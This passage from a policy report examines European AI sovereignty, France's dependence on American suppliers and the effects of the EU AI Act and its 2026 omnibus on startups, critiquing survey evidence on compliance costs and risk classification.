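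The medium-sized companies that concerned Fogelman Soulié in 2018 would avoid most of the direct cost, because the tax incentive covers only large listed groups and the quotas apply to public buyers. But they would suffer if governments went further. SKEMA Publika (2025), the think tank of the French business school SKEMA, discusses a proposed "Buy European Act" as part of a package of incentives and binding measures. The act's effect on small companies would depend largely on whether it required them to switch suppliers or only rewarded those that did.

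A company that has built its work around one supplier also has little choice but to pay when that supplier raises its prices. In December 2025 Microsoft announced increases of up to 33% for its office software from July 2026, citing the addition of AI as the reason.

Open models offer a cheaper way to gain some independence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. A French company can run such a model on its own servers, and the developer cannot switch it off. However, none of the 16 notable releases Mozilla examined came with full information about its training data, so users can adapt these models but could not rebuild them. They also rely on the developers to keep publishing new ones.

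France also builds its AI on American hardware. Euronews' *IA : face aux États-Unis et à la Chine* (2026) reported in October that Nvidia is investing nearly $10 billion in Europe while the French government promotes AI sovereignty. Part of any subsidy for a French AI service therefore goes to an American chipmaker, and the US government could restrict exports of the chips.

This objection rules out complete sovereignty, but there is still a case for European hosting. American law can compel an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores in Europe. Nvidia does not hold the data processed on the chips it sells, so a hospital can still avoid this important risk by choosing a French host that uses them. Loupia (2026), in *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance*, reports that the state has granted €20 million to Thales, Bull and three partners, which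 must build a French cloud and AI service for sensitive data by the end of 2028.

### Europe's position at the end of 2026

The strongest public models are American, and the best downloadable ones are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on 3 December using an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Origin | Type | Score | Days behind the best public closed models |
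|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Closed | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Downloadable | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | Downloadable | 323 | 177 |

None of the leading models he names is European. The situation was similar in February 2025, when Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, counted eight American and two Chinese models in the top ten.

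Europe is weakest in the most advanced AI models, which need the most capital. It does better on broader measures. Byrne and colleagues estimate the EU's share of global AI activity at 15–17%, close to its share of the world economy, though such market estimates are rough.

In 2025 North America attracted about $162 billion of AI investment and Europe $19 billion, according to the association's white paper. The largest funding rounds included $13 billion for Anthropic and about $1.5 billion for Mistral, the leading French developer of language models, both in the third quarter.

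Europe is also short of computing power. The Commission's experts named it, along with the energy to run it, as the most urgent priority for the next two years. They thought the next one to two years could be decisive. The EU has announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, as well as a wider €200 billion investment plan, but Byrne and colleagues warn that the money may be spread too thinly. The experts considered less advanced models an imperfect substitute for the best ones, so they also wanted Europe to use its large market and industrial strengths to bargain for access to foreign models.

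French politicians now largely agree that the country should reduce its dependence. In September 2026, ministers signed an agreement with software industry groups to speed up the state's use of sovereign products, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. In December, five presidential candidates all called for "sovereign" AI in a televised debate. But Loupia (2026), in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?*, found that they disagreed on whether to tax AI and on the EU's digital rules. France therefore still lacks the precise common vision that Fogelman Soulié found missing in Europe in 2018.

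## What the EU AI Act means for startups and smaller companies

In December 2022, appliedAI and several national AI associations warned that the AI Act, which the EU institutions were still negotiating, would hold back European startups. The warning appeared in Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which lists Fogelman Soulié as a contributor, although its two authors worked for appliedAI. The partners surveyed 113 startups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and 15 venture capital firms.

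A third of the startups expected their main product to be high-risk, or half if those that were unsure are included. The Commission had assumed that 5 to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. About 45% of the startups considered their product general-purpose AI. Half of the startups expected the Act to slow their development work, and 73% of the investors expected it to make European AI startups less competitive.

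The investors' answer is weak evidence, because 73% of them is about 11 firms. They had also read in the questionnaire that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and that another 17% might be, which could have made them more pessimistic. Only 60% had looked at the Act before, and only superficially.

According to the summary, 16% of startups were thinking of giving up AI or leaving the EU. In the body of the report, that figure is about 12%, and 16% is the share that expected the Act to help them, so the summary probably uses the wrong number. Startups could also choose several answers to the question, and the chart covers 142 answers, so the percentages may be shares of answers rather than of startups.

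### How many products are high-risk

Most of the Act's costs fall on high-risk systems, so the total cost depends largely on how many there are. The Commission's estimate covered AI systems in general, including tools such as spam filters that are rarely a company's main product, while the survey asked each startup only about its flagship product. The startups also classified their own products, and 35% had not studied the Act before the survey. The associations probably reached mostly startups in their own networks, where worried founders had more reason to reply.

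A follow-up study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), avoided some of these problems. Staff at appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies use in ordinary functions such as purchasing and accounting. They judged 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, and thought one system might be illegal. If every unclear case were high-risk, the high-risk share would reach 58%. Discussions with the EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk, but appliedAI expected cautious companies to treat them as high-risk anyway.

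The share of high-risk systems varied widely by business function. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk, but none of the 14 for marketing and sales were. A startup that sells recruitment software therefore faces very different obligations under the Act from one that sells software for writing advertisements.

appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) is later and larger, covering 641 systems, mostly from Germany. Almost three in ten were high-risk, and the risk class of about one in ten was unclear. All three counts predate the final Act's exception for minor tasks. The Commission probably assumed too low a share of high-risk systems for the draft that startups were reading in 2022, but these studies don't measure the share under today's law.

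The 45% figure for general-purpose AI is the survey's most outdated result. The questionnaire defined the term so broadly that speech or image recognition could qualify. The adopted rules apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude a model built only to transcribe speech, regardless of its size. A startup that adapts another company's model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few of the surveyed startups are likely to build a general-purpose model or adapt one on that scale.

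### What compliance costs

Of the 63 startups that estimated their costs, half gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000, and about a fifth expected to pay more. The questionnaire had just shown them the Commission's estimates for a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product: €193,000 to €330,050 if it had no quality-management system, and €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had one. People asked to guess an unfamiliar cost tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the answers hardly confirm the Commission's figures.

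Most of the compliance cost comes from the quality-management system, meaning the company's written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The Commission's 2021 proposal put the cost of meeting the technical requirements for one average AI system at only €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify them. Large manufacturers usually have a quality-management system already. One French startup said in the survey that it could not estimate the cost because it had four people and nobody in charge of quality.

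The final Act reduces this problem by letting companies scale their quality-management systems to their size and letting the smallest firms use a simplified version. The 2022 estimates therefore probably overstate what a four-person startup must spend, though someone at the startup still has to do the compliance work.

The survey also included an interview with a healthcare startup that was developing software to warn intensive-care staff of dangerous pressure in a patient's brain. Certification as a medical device would cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about a year. The founders could not estimate what the AI Act would add, and were considering a move into music software, which is "also fun, but it won't save lives". Most of the costs they could name came from older laws. Their case shows how a new law can push a company that already struggles with existing ones to consider leaving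 its field, but it does not show that the AI Act is the main burden.

The number of AI startups in France doubled between 2021 and 2025, so the predicted exodus has not happened there so far. This only partly tests the prediction, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Investors can act before they do, and one said in the survey that it had already moved a high-risk startup's legal base to the United States.

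### What the association asked for in 2023

In February 2023, two months after the survey, Hub France IA published its formal position, *Position paper on general approach of the proposed Artificial intelligence Act*, which comments on the draft that EU governments had agreed in December. Fogelman Soulié is the first of its four listed contacts, and the contributing companies include the postal group La Poste and the railway company SNCF. According to Hub France IA's press release, *Un Position Paper sur l’AI Act pour porter d’une seule voix* (2023), the paper had thirty co-signatories. They supported the Act as long as it led to trustworthy and sovereign AI that respected citizens and served companies and public bodies.

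The tone here is much more positive than in the survey report. The association called high-risk compliance "a concrete lever to make the European Union a trusted third party", because it would build some of the High-Level Expert Group's principles into products. It also thought applying the rules to foreign suppliers could give European companies an advantage. This argument resembles Fogelman Soulié's 2018 case for an ethics mark. But the startups in the survey had mainly expected the rules to benefit American technology groups and other foreign competitors.

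A trusted third party normally checks a seller's claims for the buyer. Under the Act, an outside body does this for many medical devices but not for hiring tools. Authorities can inspect a hiring tool later, so its CE mark is more reliable than an advertisement, but the buyer still mostly has to trust the seller.

Hub France IA objected mainly to how the draft AI Act treated general-purpose AI. The draft would have applied high-risk requirements to models that might end up in high-risk systems. Hub France IA argued that developers cannot foresee every use, especially when many people build an open-source model together. It wanted requirements to vary with the developer's situation so that startups would not face heavy constraints.

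A startup that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot describe training data it has never seen. If the model's developer had no obligations to the startup, the startup would be responsible for something it could not inspect. Under the final Act, the developer must document the model and pass information on to the startup, which must meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Open-source developers are exempt from much of the documentation unless their models are among the most powerful.

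The association also found the definition of an AI system vague, because it relied on "autonomy" without specifying how much was necessary. The final definition still uses the word. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now links to guidelines on how to apply the definition.

| Request in February 2023 | AI Act of 2024 | After the AI omnibus of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated duties for general-purpose AI | Basic duties for most models, stricter ones for the most powerful | Stronger central supervision |
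| Lighter treatment where AI plays only an accessory role | Exception for minor tasks, but never for profiling | No change |
| Second thoughts about listing life and health insurance as high-risk | Both stay on the list | No change |
| Testing methods left to standards | Tests must use metrics and thresholds set in advance | No change |
| Fewer governing bodies | A new AI Office, board, advisory forum and scientific panel, plus national authorities | More powers for the AI Office |
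| Sandboxes that can suspend some obligations | No fines for participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith | Later deadline; EU-level sandbox possible |
| Lower penalties for small firms | The lower of two ceilings applies | Small mid-caps benefit too |
| Three years before the rules apply | Two years for uses such as hiring | Three years and four months |

The lower penalties are worth a lot to a small company. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A startup pays at most the lower of the two, which is €60,000 if its turnover is €2 million.

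The position paper welcomed these lower penalties, along with priority access to sandboxes and help with compliance costs. The survey report, which also carried the association's name, had said that exceptions for SMEs "do not help", because startups want to grow and would have to redo their work once they passed the size limit. The two views are compatible if "exceptions" means exemptions from the technical requirements, a distinction the association did not make. A company that lost such an exemption on reaching 250 employees would face an expensive rebuild of its product, but losing lower fines or priority access to sandboxes would not require one.

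### Guides, standards and sandboxes

By February 2024 the negotiators had agreed on the Act, and the association concentrated on how to apply it. Five of its 40 measures for generative AI concern the Act's application. In measure 24 the association asks for balanced and gradual application, and in measure 25 for practical help for companies that supply or use AI. In the other three it calls for easier access to compliance tools, research on trustworthiness, and the use of cyber-risk advice from NIST, the American standards institute.

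Measure 25 also proposes that companies report problems to the authorities, so that the Commission can correct the most troublesome rules through delegated acts, which don't require a full new law. These acts can change the list of high-risk uses, for example, but they cannot rewrite the main requirements, and postponing the high-risk duties took new legislation.

Hub France IA's *AI Act* (2024), a calendar from July of that year, advises companies to list their AI systems and models, work out the risk level and their own role for each, and then set out the duties that apply. It also advises them to withdraw or change any banned system, document their compliance and train staff. The steps are still sensible, but the omnibus has made some of the dates obsolete. Hub France IA and the consultancy Wavestone later wrote an introductory guide to trustworthy AI for organisations of every size.

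Guides cannot replace technical standards. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, and harmonised standards are meant to show small companies what an inspector will accept. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026 and covers quality management, where startups face the largest cost. The rest were still in development then, 14 months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

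Startups wanted sandboxes to provide shared test data, advice from sector experts and protection from penalties. Some doubted the whole idea. One wrote that an AI product "needs paying customers", who are found in the real world and not in a sandbox, and another feared having to reveal how it had solved technical problems. In measure 10, the association also recommends that sandboxes offer substantial computing power, which would make them useful to generative AI startups even without the legal advice.

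Each EU country now has until 2 August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a year later than the Act first required. A recruitment startup that enters a sandbox on that date will have four months to learn from it before the high-risk duties apply.

### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, mainly because the standards were late. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) records that members approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the omnibus became law on 27 July, which was six days before the original deadline for high-risk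 systems.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient and whose failure would not endanger anyone. Machinery makers will follow their own sector's safety rules. Registration in the EU database requires less information.

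Several concessions to SMEs now extend to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and meet a financial limit. The text of the law, in the Council of the EU's *Résultat de la première lecture du Parlement européen* (2026), explains that growing companies should not suddenly face the rules for large ones. This partly addresses the complaint in the 2022 survey, since the threshold remains but is now at a size that most startups never reach.

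Companies that only use AI gain less, because their duties were already light. The main change for them is that they must support their employees' knowledge of AI, whereas the 2024 text required them to ensure that it was sufficient.

### The dispute over the omnibus

Hub France IA does not appear to have published a position on the omnibus. The closest text is a paper in which the European AI Forum (2025), a network Hub France IA co-founded, called for simpler rules for AI startups and SMEs a month before the Commission's proposal. The paper does not show what the association or Fogelman Soulié thinks of the final law.

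In March 2026, France Digitale, which represents French startups and investors, called the proposal "generally beneficial" to startups and growing companies. It opposed the Commission's original plan to link the start date to the availability of standards and other support, and wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. It got the dates it requested. It also wanted free access to sandboxes, EU-level sandboxes and an end to the duty on staff knowledge. The AI Office may now open its own sandbox, but the duty remains in a weaker form.

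Because the dates are fixed, startups will have to comply without the remaining standards or ask for another postponement if those standards are late again. France Digitale wanted the Commission's guidelines at least six months in advance, but that would not solve the problem, because guidelines do not give a company the presumption of compliance that a standard does.

Renaissance Numérique's *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026) accepts that some changes are useful but objects to the delay and the haste. It argues that the EU should have set a realistic timetable from the start. When the EU reopens a law before it fully applies, companies learn to wait instead of preparing. The delay hurts startups that prepared early, because they have paid for compliance that their competitors can put off until the end of 2027. But enforcing the rules on time would have hurt small firms more, since they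 are least able to work out the technical details without standards.

Renaissance Numérique also fears that repeated exemptions for SMEs and small mid-caps will create two legal regimes. The Act is supposed to regulate according to risk, and an unfair hiring tool harms applicants just as much if a small company made it. This is a strong argument against exempting small firms from bias checks, but a weaker one against lower fines or shorter paperwork, which make up much of the relief.

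Other critics disagree about whether the omnibus goes too far or not far enough. In July 2025, before the proposal came out, 43 associations urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. When it was published, the head of the consumer organisation BEUC told Euronews (2025) that it would benefit large technology companies almost exclusively. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and Brussels has only gained time. Raposo is largely right for a recruitment startup, because nearly all the requirements remain, but a manufacturer whose AI no longer counts as a safety component gains much more.

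In *Omnibus numérique européen* (2026), the French senators on the European affairs committee accepted a delay to fixed dates and welcomed the relief for small mid-caps, but criticised rushed lawmaking under pressure from the large platforms. They worried most about sensitive data, because the omnibus lets more companies process information such as ethnic origin or health when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The senators saw a danger of misuse and discrimination. France Digitale, by contrast, wanted startups to have more freedom than the governments were proposing.

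A startup can hardly check whether its software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to one, but collecting that information creates a file that somebody could steal or misuse. The final law allows companies to process such data only under strict safeguards, which a small company may find as hard to implement as the bias test itself.
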